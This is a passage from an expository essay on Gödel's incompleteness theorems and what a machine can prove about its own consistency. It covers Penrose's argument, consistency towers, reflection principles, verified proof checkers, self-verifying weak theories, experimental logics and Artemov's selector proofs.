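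Not everyone accepts this diagnosis. *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* proposes an interpretation on which both steps are legitimate, but does not claim that this makes the argument fully conclusive. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, finds that the premises are inconsistent if truth and knowability are unrestricted, and that the usual restrictions either invalidate the reasoning or require extra presuppositions. Stern shows that no consistent theory can straightforwardly formalize the argument. He constructs a reasonable theory in which Penrose's overall strategy gives a sound argument, but considers that argument intuitively implausible.

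So Penrose has not shown that we are not machines. Chalmers draws a weaker conclusion, that a reasoner that knows it is sound cannot also know that it is F. This conclusion is much better supported, because Reinhardt proved a version of it from explicit assumptions.

### What a machine can know about its own list

A machine that knows its program, but not that the program is sound, can still learn a lot about itself. If it will eventually list A, it can confirm this by running a copy of its program until A appears. But "I will never list A" is a Π1 sentence, and no finite run of the program confirms it.

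The same difference appears in *Recursive Self-Identification at the Σ1/Π1 Boundary* (2026). Cantone, Omodeo and Savino ask for which classes of sentences a sound machine, one that lists only true sentences of arithmetic, can list all the truths. They call this "recursive self-identification", but the machine does not have to know its program or anything else about itself. If a program can decide which sentences belong to a class, then a sound machine can list all the truths in the class if and only if some program can list exactly those truths.

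Such a machine exists for Σ1 sentences, which have the form "some number passes this mechanical test". It doesn't exist for Π1 sentences or for any more complex level of the standard classification of arithmetical sentences. The paper appeared in August 2026 in the proceedings of an Italian conference on computational logic and does not describe how it was reviewed. However, its proofs are short, and Cantone and his colleagues do not claim to strengthen the classical theorems. They show that their result for Π1 sentences is equivalent to Gödel's first theorem for sound systems.

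The classification concerns whole classes, so it doesn't rule out a sound machine knowing a particular Π1 truth. For example, a program can list the class that contains only Con(PA), since that class has just one sentence. To show that a machine cannot know its own consistency, we still need Gödel's second theorem.

### Knowing about other machines

A machine can know both another machine's program and that the other machine is sound. Alexander reports a result from his dissertation about a sequence of machines M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on. Each machine knows the exact program of every machine in the sequence, including its own, and knows that every earlier machine is sound. M₅, for example, knows that M₀ to M₄ are sound, but not that it is sound itself. In another version, each machine also knows that it is sound itself, but it knows the exact programs of only the earlier machines. Alexander allows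 other orderings too, provided that they contain no infinite descending chain, in which each machine knows that the next is sound and there is no last machine. No such chain can exist if its machines know some elementary facts about computable ordinals.

Two machines cannot each know the other's program and know that the other is sound. Suppose that M and N do. M can run N's program until it outputs the statements that M is sound and that M has a particular program. Since M knows that N is sound, it can conclude that both statements are true. M then knows both its own program and that the program is sound, which Reinhardt's theorem rules out.

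## What happens when reliability is added as an axiom?

A programmer who trusts a formal system F can add to it the axiom that it is reliable. An axiom that F is usually right would be of little use, because no proof could rely on any particular conclusion of F. Logicians therefore study axioms that allow no exceptions, which state that F is consistent or that it is sound. Adding the axiom that F is consistent normally gives a stronger system, but adding an axiom that the enlarged system, including the new axiom itself, is consistent gives a contradiction.

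### Trusting the old system or the new one

Suppose F is sound and meets the hypotheses of Gödel's second theorem, and let F₁ be F plus the axiom Con(F). Since Con(F) is true, F₁ is also sound. F₁ proves Con(F) by citing the axiom, and it proves the Gödel sentence G(F) because PA proves that Con(F) implies G(F). But the second theorem also applies to F₁, so F₁ does not prove Con(F₁).

The assumption that F is sound matters here. Penrose wrote in *Shadows of the Mind* that if F is consistent, then F plus its Gödel sentence is consistent. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, gives the counterexample of PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", a consistent system that becomes inconsistent when we add the true statement that it is consistent. The truth of the new axiom therefore doesn't guarantee that the extended system F₁ is consistent, but the 1-consistency of F does. Feferman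 notes that F₁ is then 1-consistent too, so the step can be repeated.

Now suppose the programmer dislikes the fact that each new axiom covers only the system before it, and wants a sentence S that asserts the consistency of F together with S itself. Gödel's construction supplies one:

1. F ⊢ S ↔ Con(F + S).
2. F + S has S as an axiom, so by line 1 it proves Con(F + S).
3. F + S contains F, so it meets the hypotheses of the second theorem. No consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency.
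4. Therefore F + S is inconsistent.

So S is false, and F proves its negation. This holds for every F, including PA, even though Con(F) is true whenever F is consistent. Adding axioms asserting that whatever the enlarged system proves is true has the same result, because one of them implies that the enlarged system does not prove 0 = 1.

*The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* says that a mathematical system cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent. This is right if "its own soundness" includes the soundness of the axiom that makes the assertion, and if the system meets the hypotheses of the second incompleteness theorem. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) studies systems with so little arithmetic that a sentence like S can be added without making them inconsistent.

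### The first levels and their limit

F₁ does not prove its own consistency, but the programmer can add Con(F₁) as a further axiom, and then do the same for the resulting system. If F is sound, every system in this sequence is sound and strictly stronger than the one before.

| System | Axioms | Proves the consistency of | Does not prove the consistency of |
|---|---|---|---|
| F₁ | F and Con(F) | F | F₁ |
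| F₂ | F₁ and Con(F₁) | F, F₁ | F₂ |
| F₃ | F₂ and Con(F₂) | F, F₁, F₂ | F₃ |
| Fω | The axioms of F, F₁, F₂, F₃ and so on | F and every Fₙ | Fω |

Fω is still a formal system, because a program can list its axioms. Any proof in Fω uses only finitely many axioms, so a contradiction in Fω would already be a contradiction in some Fₙ. Con(Fω) is therefore equivalent to the statement that every Fₙ is consistent. Fω proves the consistency of each particular Fₙ but does not prove that every Fₙ is consistent. Similarly, F proves of each particular number that it does not code a proof of 0 = 1, but does not prove that no number codes such a proof.

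None of this would reassure someone who doubted F, since the one-line proof of Con(F) repeats what the programmer assumed. Alan Turing was the first to extend such towers past the finite levels. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), he built one on a system whose theorems about numbers he could not vouch for, and concluded that it would be "most unsound" to use the result as a foundation. A consistency proof that uses different assumptions gives a doubter more help. Feferman describes how proof theorists reduce the consistency of F to that of another system F′, which is progress whenever we have better reasons to accept F′ than to accept F.

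### Continuing through the ordinals

The tower can continue past Fω, using the ordinal numbers, which extend the counting numbers. The ordinal ω comes after all the finite ones, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω × 2, and much later ω × ω. At each successor, such as ω + 1, the programmer adds a consistency statement, and at each limit, such as ω × 2, collects everything so far.

To write Con(Fω) in the language of arithmetic, however, we need a formula that describes the axioms of Fω, and Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, points out that many formulas do this. For theories beyond Fω, the programmer needs a notation for each ordinal, which is in effect a program that specifies an ordering of the right length. Many programs specify the same ordinal. The ordering must also be a well-ordering, with no infinite descending sequence, and no general procedure can check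 this.

Turing proved that for every true Π1 sentence there is a notation for ω + 1 such that the tower along that notation, starting from PA, proves the sentence. Goldbach's conjecture is a Π1 sentence, so if it is true, one of these towers proves it just one step past the first limit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing’s and Feferman’s Results on Recursive Progressions* explains the trick behind the proof and gives a simpler version that needs no ordinals. We can describe a list of axioms as "all the axioms of PA, and also 0 = 1 if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes." If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the list contains exactly the axioms of PA. But the statement that the axioms on the list are consistent implies Goldbach's conjecture, since a counterexample would put 0 = 1 on the list. PA can prove this implication. So if we add to PA the statement that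 PA is consistent, with PA described in this way, we can prove the conjecture.

Turing's proof puts a similar clause in the notation for ω. If the conjecture had a counterexample, the notation would refer back to itself, and the resulting system would contain axioms about its own reliability. It would be inconsistent for the same reason as F + S. The proof doesn't use the consistency statements at the finite levels. It goes to ω + 1 only because such a clause cannot be introduced before the first limit.

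Using the theorem requires knowing that the notation is genuine, and this requires knowing that Goldbach's conjecture is true. Turing saw this problem and remarked that his theorem "as usual is of no value", because anyone who used it to prove Fermat's last theorem would be assuming Fermat's theorem when accepting a certain formula as a notation for an ordinal. He divided mathematical reasoning into "intuition", the making of spontaneous judgments, and "ingenuity", the arranging of propositions so that those judgments become easy. In a tower of systems, recognizing a notation takes intuition, and a machine can do the rest.

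Turing hoped that towers would also settle Π2 sentences, which have the form "for every number x there is a number y such that the pair passes this mechanical test". Feferman showed in 1962 that consistency statements are not enough for this, and neither is local reflection, which adds □A → A for each sentence A. If the level below proves A, it already proves □A → A. If it does not prove A, then "A is not provable there" is a true Π1 sentence that implies the axiom. So everything in the tower follows from PA and the true Π1 sentences, which together do not prove every true Π2 sentence.

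Feferman then considered uniform reflection, which adds for each formula A(x) the statement that for every number x, if the system proves A(x), then A(x) is true. He showed that every true sentence of arithmetic is then provable in the tower along some notation, and that no levels beyond a fixed ordinal are needed. In *Feferman's completeness theorem*, Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) found the exact bounds for towers that may follow any computable well-ordering. For example, ω + 1 levels are enough to prove every true Π3 sentence (three alternating quantifiers, beginning with "for every"), but some true Π2 sentences cannot be proved with only ω levels.

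These results do not give a machine a method for finding truths. A machine that fixes one notation in advance is using a single formal system, and, as Pakhomov and his colleagues note, no consistent system of this kind proves every true Π1 sentence. To prove them all, the machine would have to keep choosing notations as it moved up through the ordinals. Feferman proved that some paths through all the computable ordinals lead to every arithmetical truth. But according to Walsh, identifying such a path is harder than identifying the arithmetical truths themselves.

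Logicians can exclude the trick by agreeing on a natural notation beforehand, which makes the height of the tower a meaningful measure. Walsh describes one such measure, due to Lev Beklemishev, which counts how many times one must add consistency statements to a weak base theory to obtain the Π1 theorems of a given system. For PA the count is ε₀, the length of the ordering that Gentzen used in his consistency proof, and for PA plus Con(PA) it is ε₀ × 2. Examples of natural notations are easy to give, but *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024) reports that we still lack a general account of what makes a notation natural. Without one, we cannot write a program that accepts all and only the natural notations.

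### Automating the step of trust

McCullough's story about a mathematician shows where automation has to stop. The mathematician proves facts about arithmetic, notices that he is following fixed rules, and writes a program that produces everything he could prove by them. He is confident that the rules are right, so he accepts the Gödel sentence of the resulting theory and adds it to form a second theory. He repeats the step to form a third, and so on. He then notices that this process is mechanical too, and builds an "Omega theory" that contains every theory in the sequence. He adds its Gödel sentence and starts again, producing a second Omega theory, a third, and eventually an "Omega-squared theory" that combines all the Omega theories.

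Throughout, he seems to use only two rules. A statement is unassailably true if it is a theorem of PA or the Gödel sentence G(T) of a theory T that consists only of unassailable truths. Neither rule seems able to introduce an error, since a theory that contains only truths is consistent and its Gödel sentence is true. One might therefore write a program that applies both rules forever and conclude that everything it produces is consistent.

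Let U be the theory that such a program produces. If the mathematician is right, U consists only of unassailable truths, and the rule about Gödel sentences requires him to accept G(U). If the program also takes this step, U proves its own Gödel sentence and is therefore inconsistent. If it does not, the program has not captured all of his reasoning, because he can take the step. McCullough concludes that the mathematician must either leave some of his reasoning unformalized or end up with a contradiction.

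Turing's trick explains how such innocent-looking rules can have this result. Taken literally, the rule applies to every theory that consists of unassailable truths, whether or not anyone can tell. The list "the axioms of PA, and 0 = 1 if Goldbach's conjecture fails" describes such a theory if the conjecture is true. So on this reading, the rules yield every true Π1 sentence. The resulting collection is consistent, but no program can list it. A program can apply the rule only to theories that pass some mechanical test, and any such test will either reject some theories that qualify or accept some that do not.

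People are no better off than machines here. In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, McCarthy (1995) imagines a debate in which a critic says that Gödel's theorem gives a true sentence that a robot cannot prove. The defender answers that the robot can run the same construction on its own system and move to a stronger one. The critic then says that the robot's program limits how far it can repeat this step through the ordinals, and that a human could work out the limit by inspecting the program. But to go further, the human must establish that a longer notation describes a well-ordering, and the defender asks which axioms the human will use. A machine that designs its own successors must answer the same question to prove that they are trustworthy.

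### Does accepting F commit someone to its reflection principle?

Most people who use PA have no doubts about it and have never thought about its reflection principle. Philosophers disagree about whether these people have, in some sense, already accepted the principle. Those who think so hold what Walter Dean calls the "implicit commitment thesis", that anyone who accepts F is committed to further statements that F does not prove, such as that F is sound.

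The thesis is appealing because it would be strange to assert every theorem of F while leaving open whether those theorems are true. Feferman treated reflection principles as a way of making explicit the trust we already place in a system when we use it. Leon Horsten has argued that someone who reflects on accepting F can come to a warranted belief in its consistency without having an argument that justifies the belief. This fits the fact that any proof of Con(F) has to use something that F does not prove.

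*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) summarizes how Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai derive the commitment from two more modest principles. The first, invariance, is roughly that if weak arithmetic can verify that one theory proves everything another does, then accepting the stronger theory carries all the commitments of accepting the weaker one. The second is roughly that someone who accepts a theory is committed to a general statement when all of its instances are among the theory's axioms.

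The argument uses the fact that, for any numbers n and k and any formula A(x), F proves the sentence "if n codes a proof of A(k), then A(k)". If n does code such a proof, F proves A(k), and if it doesn't, F proves that it doesn't. Adding all of these sentences to F as axioms doesn't change what F proves, so by invariance the commitments stay the same. But now that each of these sentences is an axiom, anyone who accepts F is committed to the general statement for all n and k, which is uniform reflection.

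Dean objects that the thesis rules out some reasonable positions. One is that of a finitist who accepts exactly what elementary, finitary reasoning supports, assumed here to be primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA). For each number n, PRA can prove in n small steps of logic that if 0 has a property, and the property always passes from a number to the next, then n has it. Uniform reflection for PRA turns these instances into the full induction principle of PA, which the finitist has deliberately not accepted. So if the thesis is right, nobody can accept only PRA.

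Both sides can agree about the mathematics, but they disagree about whether someone who accepts every instance of a statement, and knows that F proves every instance, must also accept the general statement. Łełyk and Nicolai include this step in their account of acceptance, and the finitist rejects it. Their derivation is therefore unlikely to persuade Dean, but it shows how little one has to grant for the reflection principle to follow. The thesis is most plausible for someone who accepts F because they believe it is sound, since that belief already supports the reflection principle. Someone who accepts F for other reasons could treat its soundness as a revisable guess and not use it in proofs.

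For a machine, the thesis would not remove the limits described above. If accepting F commits the machine to the reflection principle for F, then accepting F together with that principle commits it to a reflection principle for the combined system, and so on. A machine programmed to assert all of its commitments, including those from its own program, would be in the same position as McCullough's mathematician.

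### Verified proof checkers

Proof checkers are a practical example of programs that people would like to trust completely. They are designed to accept a formal proof only if every step obeys the rules of some logic. A checker can still accept a false theorem if its logic is unsound or its code has a bug. Gödel's theorem limits what the checker can prove about its logic, but it doesn't prevent the checker from verifying a proof that its own code follows the rules.

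In 2006 John Harrison studied HOL Light, a checker for higher-order logic whose core is only about 400 lines of code. He described the core in the language of HOL Light and used HOL Light to prove that its rules are sound. Since soundness implies consistency, he couldn't do this for the full logic without extra assumptions. He showed instead that the full logic proves the soundness of a weakened version without the axiom of infinity, which says that an infinite collection exists. He also showed that the full logic plus a new axiom, which says that a very large collection exists, proves the soundness of the full logic. The second proof required a stronger system, much as proving Con(F) requires F₁.

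Harrison's model of the program left out the rules for introducing definitions. Ramana Kumar and colleagues later included them, and a checker called Candle, presented in 2022, has a correctness proof that extends down to the machine code. That proof still depends on an assumption about the size of the universe of sets.

The MetaRocq project does something similar for Rocq, a proof checker known as Coq until 2025. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues described the core of Rocq's logic inside Rocq, wrote a checker for it, and proved the checker correct. They reported in 2020 that the underlying theory was stable but that people had found about one critical bug a year in the existing checker, so verifying the code is well worth doing. The proof assumes normalization, the claim that every computation the logic allows eventually ends. Normalization implies that the logic is consistent, so if Rocq is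 consistent, it cannot prove this assumption about its full logic.

Mario Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean, a proof checker for Lean, in Lean itself. When he presented it in 2024, it could check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and took 20 to 50 percent longer than the standard checker. It was already useful as a second check, since a bug in one program may not occur in the other. Carneiro had also started, but not finished, a proof in Lean that the code correctly implements Lean's logic. Even a finished proof would leave the consistency of that logic as an assumption. Carneiro had earlier justified that assumption from outside Lean, using ZFC with added axioms asserting that very large sets called inaccessible cardinals exist.

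## Can a system be designed to prove its own consistency?

A system can prove its own consistency only if its designer gives up one of the hypotheses of Gödel's second theorem. Logicians have done this with systems that contain less arithmetic, define "theorem" in an unusual way, or withdraw theorems, so that no program can list the ones the system keeps permanently. They have also had systems prove something weaker than Con(F), for instance that each finite part of F is consistent.

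Such a proof doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to believe that F is consistent, because an inconsistent F would have one too. It gives us a reason only if we have grounds for accepting its premises that don't depend on F having proved them.

### Weaker arithmetic

The computer scientist Dan Willard studied systems with an axiom that, like the sentence S of the previous section, asserts the consistency of the system that contains it. Such an axiom produces a contradiction in PA, but Willard found that it need not do so in a system that cannot prove that every two numbers have a product.

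Products matter because code numbers are large. Adding a number to itself makes its binary form one digit longer, but multiplying it by itself roughly doubles the number of digits. Gödel's argument turns a proof of A into a much longer proof that A is provable, and the system has to prove that a code for the longer proof exists. It may be unable to do this if it can prove that sums always exist but not that products do. Such a system can still express facts about multiplication by using division, which never produces a number larger than the one it starts from. For example, it can express 6 × 7 = 42 as "42 divided by 7 is 6, with no remainder". Willard (2018) reports in *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* that his systems can even prove PA's Π1 theorems in a translated form.

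How much arithmetic is too much depends on the kind of proof. Ordinary, or Hilbert-style, proofs may use earlier theorems as lemmas. The method of semantic tableaux breaks the negation of a sentence into parts until every case contains a contradiction, and it has no such shortcut. A contradiction has a tableau proof whenever it has an ordinary one, but the tableau proof may be so much longer that a weak system cannot prove that its code exists. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* gives these limits:

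| The system's axioms state that | Kind of proof | Can it prove that no such proof yields a contradiction? |
|---|---|---|
| Not even successors always exist | Ordinary | Some systems can |
| Successors always exist | Ordinary | No natural system can |
| Sums always exist | Tableau | Some systems can |
| Products always exist | Tableau | No natural system can |

Pavel Pudlák proved that no consistent formal system containing Robinson arithmetic can prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs, even though Robinson arithmetic is too weak for the standard proofs of Gödel's second theorem.

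Willard's systems prove their own consistency by citing an axiom, and an inconsistent system could cite the same axiom. He calls a system "self-justifying" only if it verifies its own consistency and is in fact consistent, and he observes that most systems that meet the first requirement fail the second. He therefore has to prove his systems consistent separately, from outside them, and our reason to believe they are consistent comes from that proof.

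*A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (Pakhomov, 2019) gives a more natural example. The theory's consistency statement is a theorem, and none of the axioms mention consistency, so the result doesn't look like a trick. But someone who doubts the axioms still has no reason to accept what follows from them.

### Building consistency into the definition of a theorem

In *Arithmetization of Metamathematics in a General Setting* (1960), Feferman left PA as it was and changed only the formula that describes its axioms. Suppose we arrange the axioms in order of their code numbers and admit an axiom only if no contradiction follows from it together with the axioms before it. PA can then prove that the admitted axioms are consistent:

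1. Suppose that a contradiction follows from admitted axioms.
2. The derivation uses only finitely many of them. Let A be the one that comes last in the order. (There must be one, because PA can prove that logic alone yields no contradiction.)
3. A contradiction then follows from A and the axioms before it.
4. So A is not admitted, which contradicts the supposition.

To see how little this establishes, consider a list of four axioms about a number n:

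1. n is even.
2. If n is even, then n² is even.
3. n² is not even.
4. n is greater than 10.

The definition includes axioms 1 and 2 and excludes axiom 3, which contradicts them. It also excludes axiom 4, which is harmless, because axioms 1 through 4 together lead to a contradiction. Feferman's argument shows that the included axioms are consistent. But the same argument works for any list, so it doesn't show whether the original list is consistent.

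If PA is consistent, the new formula admits every axiom of PA and so describes the same system as the usual one. But PA cannot prove that every axiom is admitted, because it would then prove Con(PA). The third derivability condition is the hypothesis that fails, because "A follows from admitted axioms" includes the claim that no contradiction will ever follow from certain axioms, which no finite calculation can verify. Albert Visser studied the logic of systems with this kind of built-in consistency, where a proof counts only if the axioms it uses are consistent, in *Peano's Smart Children* (1989).

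Rosser's 1936 method can be adapted to give a definition of proof that a program can check, in which a proof of A counts only if no proof of not-A has a smaller code. PA has a proof that 0 is not 1, with some code k. This disqualifies any proof of 0 = 1 with a code above k, so PA only needs to check the numbers up to k to show that no proof of 0 = 1 counts. An inconsistent system would also pass this test if all its proofs of 0 = 1 had codes above k.

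These self-proofs have the opposite fault to Willard's. Few people would doubt their elementary reasoning, but the statement they prove can be true even if the original axioms are inconsistent.

### Withdrawing theorems

People who find a contradiction in their beliefs usually give up one of those beliefs rather than go on to believe everything. In 1975 Robert Jeroslow proposed "experimental logics" as a model of this kind of reasoning. An experimental logic is a program that determines, for each sentence and each time t, whether the sentence is accepted at t. *Experimental logics and Π30 theories* (Hájek 1977) calls a sentence "recurring" if the program accepts it at infinitely many times and "stable" if the program accepts it at all but finitely many. The logic is convergent if every recurring sentence is stable, so that no sentence alternates forever between being accepted and not accepted.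 Given the list above, such a program might accept all four axioms, discover the contradiction, withdraw axiom 3 and keep axiom 4.

Each step is mechanical, but in general no program can list the settled theorems. Godziszewski's *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge* describes a program that tests whether a formal system is consistent. It starts with the answer "yes", searches through the system's proofs, and changes its answer to "no" if it finds a contradiction. The answer changes at most once and is eventually correct. If another program could list all the systems for which the answer stays "yes", we could run it alongside a search for contradictions to decide whether any given system is consistent. We could then decide whether PA proves a sentence A by checking whether PA plus not-A is consistent, but logicians have known since the 1930s that no program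 can decide which sentences PA proves.

Gödel's assumption that a program can list the theorems therefore fails, and a convergent experimental logic can prove its own consistency. Jeroslow gave an example, and *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for Σn-definable theories* (Chao and Seraji, 2016) gives an easy-to-follow construction of such theories. In the simplest case, we start with PA and list all arithmetical sentences, with Con(PA) first. We take them in turn, adding each sentence if it is consistent with what we already have and its negation otherwise. A program can do this by trial and error. It keeps each sentence unless it finds a contradiction with the earlier ones, and then switches to the negation. Every choice is eventually final, although the program cannot detect when.

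Let T be the resulting theory. If PA is sound, T contains Con(PA). T can also prove that, for any consistent theory and any sentence A, at least one of A and not-A can be added without creating a contradiction. By induction, T proves that no step of its own construction introduces a contradiction, and therefore that T is consistent.

This conclusion is true, but T proves some false sentences. Jeroslow showed that a consistent theory of this kind that contains PA always fails to prove some true Π1 sentence. *Gödel–Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non–Recursively Enumerable Theories* (Salehi and Seraji, 2015) restates this theorem. T contains either A or not-A for every A, so it contains the negation of that true sentence. T therefore proves that some number fails a mechanical test that every number passes. T is consistent and proves its own consistency, but it is not 1-consistent. Chao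 and Seraji showed that a 1-consistent theory does not prove its own 1-consistency if it contains PA and a program can find its settled axioms by trial and error.

Kaså (2017), in *Truth and Proof in the Long Run*, evaluates what experimental logics contribute to the debate about mechanism and knowable self-consistency, a topic he took up in a 2012 article. Experimental logics refute one simple argument, that a mechanical reasoner that knows some arithmetic can never correctly include its own consistency among its conclusions. It can if its "conclusions" are the sentences it eventually settles on. But a person who claims to be consistent usually means their present beliefs. The sentences that T's program accepts at a given moment may include a contradiction it hasn't found yet. T's proof applies only to the sentences that survive, so it doesn't cover the full set of beliefs that a machine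 has to act on today.

T's proof is also no better supported than its main premise, Con(PA), which the program accepts because it has not found a contradiction so far. The unsuccessful search is some evidence that PA is consistent, but T's proof adds nothing to that evidence.

### Proofs about short derivations and finite parts

A system could instead keep all of PA and the usual definition of a theorem, and prove only that no derivation with at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. It can always prove this by checking every string of n symbols or fewer, but the number of strings grows exponentially with n. Pudlák showed that many natural theories have far shorter proofs of this statement about themselves, with lengths bounded by a polynomial in n. He conjectured that PA has no proofs this short of the same statement about PA plus Con(PA). *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and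 Pakhomov, 2017) shows that PA does have such short proofs if Con(PA) is replaced with a weaker axiom called slow consistency.

These short proofs are convenient, but an inconsistent system also has short proofs of the same statements, since it can derive them from its contradiction. Checking all the strings would be evidence that there is no short contradiction, because the check would find one if it existed. A system can prove the bounded statement without doing this check, so someone who doubts the system still has a reason to do it.

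Andrzej Mostowski showed that PA can also prove the consistency of each finite part of its axioms. For each n, a formula of arithmetic defines truth for sentences of complexity up to n, measured by how often "for every" and "there is" alternate, though no formula defines truth for all arithmetical sentences. If n is large enough for a given finite set of PA's axioms, PA proves that those axioms are true in this sense, that the rules of logic preserve truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true. (The proof first rewrites derivations so that they don't use sentences of greater complexity.) It follows that no finite list of axioms is equivalent to PA, since PA would then prove its own consistency.

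At any time, a machine that reasons in PA has used only finitely many axioms, so it can prove that those axioms are consistent. It cannot prove in general that this will still be true of the axioms it uses later. Even the limited proof is unlikely to reassure a skeptic, because it uses induction for more complex sentences than the axioms being checked do, and anyone who doubts the simpler axioms will probably doubt the more complex ones too.

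### Artemov's case-by-case proof

The logician Sergei Artemov argues that the usual understanding of Gödel's theorem is mistaken and that PA does prove its own consistency. He made the claim in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), developed it in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), and defends it against objections in a survey, *Provability of Consistency* (2026). He accepts the theorem but denies that Con(PA) expresses what Hilbert meant by consistency.

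According to Artemov, Hilbert understood consistency as a claim about each particular derivation, that it does not end in a contradiction. Logicians have long known that PA proves every instance of this claim. Artemov also requires a program s that produces a proof of each instance, and a proof in PA that s always succeeds. He calls this a selector proof. He compares it to the textbook proof that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, which gives a method for calculating the coefficients for any given pair and verifying the result.

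His selector proof uses the same partial definitions of truth as Mostowski's theorem:

1. Take any number d. If d does not code a derivation in PA, a calculation shows this.
2. If d codes a derivation, compute a bound n on the complexity of its sentences.
3. Prove line by line that each sentence in the derivation is true, using the definition of truth for complexity n.
4. Since 0 = 1 is not true by this definition, the derivation does not end in 0 = 1.

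For any d, a program s can write out this argument as a proof in PA, and PA proves that the program works. The resulting theorem is "for every d, s(d) is a proof in PA that d does not code a derivation of 0 = 1". To get Con(PA), we would have to remove the words "s(d) is a proof in PA that", and PA cannot do this for all d at once. It could if all the proofs s(d) used only one finite part of PA, because PA can prove that the relevant conclusions of such a part are true. Artemov therefore concludes that Gödel's theorem rules out only the selector proofs that stay within a finite part of PA.

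Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, leaves open whether a selector proof deserves to be called a proof of consistency. He proves that a theory F has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when the arithmetic used to verify the selector proves "if F is consistent, then W is consistent". When W is F itself, this statement is a truth of logic. The same result explains why PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA plus Con(PA), a limit that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire noticed independently in 2019. Otherwise, PA would prove that Con(PA) implies the consistency of PA plus Con(PA), so PA plus Con(PA) would prove its own consistency.

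We can also construct a selector proof without using the concept of truth. Given d, we test whether it codes a derivation of 0 = 1. If it doesn't, we write out the calculation that shows this. If it does, we use the contradiction to derive that it doesn't. Either way we get a proof, and PA can prove that the method never fails. This works for any F that contains enough arithmetic, even if F is inconsistent.

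Artemov rejects this selector as "gerrymandered". He requires an informal mathematical proof that PA is consistent and a formalization showing that the proof uses nothing beyond PA. If PA were inconsistent, the informal proof would be flawed, so he denies that every inconsistent system has the same result. He answers the complaint that this brings in an informal judgment by arguing that the argument from Gödel's theorem needs one too, because logicians have to judge that Con(PA) expresses consistency and that Rosser's version, which PA proves, does not.

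This is a fair reply about what the sentences mean, but anyone who gives it concedes the point about evidence. If the formal part can be carried out for any system, our reason for believing that PA is consistent must come from the informal part, the argument that the axioms in each derivation are true and the rules preserve truth. This is a good argument for someone who accepts induction for sentences of every complexity, but that person already accepts PA.

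One of Artemov's own examples illustrates the problem. The system Fω combines all levels of the tower of consistency axioms. Any derivation in Fω belongs to some Fₙ, and Con(Fₙ) is an axiom of Fω, so the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. When the tower starts from PA, Artemov counts this argument as a valid selector proof that Fω is consistent. If the tower starts instead from PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", the next level is already inconsistent, yet the same argument goes through word for word. To tell the consistent tower from the inconsistent one, we need to know whether the axioms are true, which the selector proof doesn't establish.

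His objection to Con(PA) is that "for every number" also covers nonstandard numbers, which can satisfy the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1" without coding an actual derivation. This is true, but it applies to every general statement of arithmetic. If it shows that Con(PA) doesn't mean that PA is consistent, it also shows that the usual formula for Goldbach's conjecture doesn't express that conjecture. Most mathematicians take both formulas to be about the ordinary numbers, and read that way, Con(PA) is true exactly when PA is consistent.

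Artemov says that his result removes a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and artificial intelligence. But if a machine has already produced a derivation, the selector gives a proof that its last line is not 0 = 1, which the machine could check more easily by reading that line. To rule out contradictions in all its future derivations, the machine would need to know that whatever the selector proves is true, and PA cannot prove this unless it is inconsistent.

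## How does guessing that one is reliable differ from assuming it?

A machine can guess that it is consistent without contradicting Gödel's theorem, because the theorem limits only what the machine can prove. The guess and the axiom may be the same sentence, Con(F), and the machine may hold them with almost equal confidence, but they differ in what the machine may do with that sentence.

Suppose the machine keeps a list of theorems and a list of guesses, with a degree of confidence beside each guess. If Con(F) is an axiom, any proof may use it as a premise, and whatever follows from it is a theorem. "I can prove A" then has a new meaning, because it covers proofs that use Con(F). If Con(F) is a guess, no proof may use it, and "I can prove A" keeps its original meaning.

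The machine can also withdraw a guess and keep every theorem of F. People sometimes give up axioms, as they did when Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in Gottlob Frege's foundations for arithmetic, but this replaces the whole system, so someone has to check which old theorems can still be proved.

### A guess held at 99.9 percent

F proves the conditional "if F is consistent, then G(F)". Suppose the machine is 99.9 percent confident of Con(F). G(F) is true whenever Con(F) is true, so the machine should be at least 99.9 percent confident of G(F). F also proves the converse, so the two figures should be equal. This creates no contradiction, because G(F) is true if and only if F does not prove it, and the machine has only guessed it.

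The machine can also accept every theorem of F while assigning a 0.1 percent probability to F being inconsistent. If F is consistent, it stays consistent when "F is inconsistent" is added as an axiom, so these opinions do not contradict each other.

Guessing that F is consistent gives the machine most of what it would get from assuming it as an axiom. Let F₁ again be F plus the axiom Con(F). Whenever F₁ proves A, F proves "if F is consistent, then A", because a proof can take Con(F) as a hypothesis instead of an axiom. The machine can therefore be at least 99.9 percent confident of every theorem of F₁. Mathematicians do the same with results that depend on the Riemann hypothesis. They may be confident of the results, but they still state them as conditional on the hypothesis.

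Saying that a conclusion holds only if the guesses behind it are true matters most when there are many guesses. If a proof used a thousand independent guesses, each 99.9 percent likely to be true, the chance that all of them were true would be about 37 percent. If the proof cited a thousand axioms instead, its conclusion would be a theorem, with no reduction in confidence for the number of axioms used.

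### Where the derivation from certainty stops

The contradiction Chalmers derived depends on condition 4, ⊢ ¬Bel(⊥), which means that the reasoner is certain it does not believe a contradiction. A reasoner that only guesses this can still prove line 10, ⊢ G ↔ ¬Bel(⊥).

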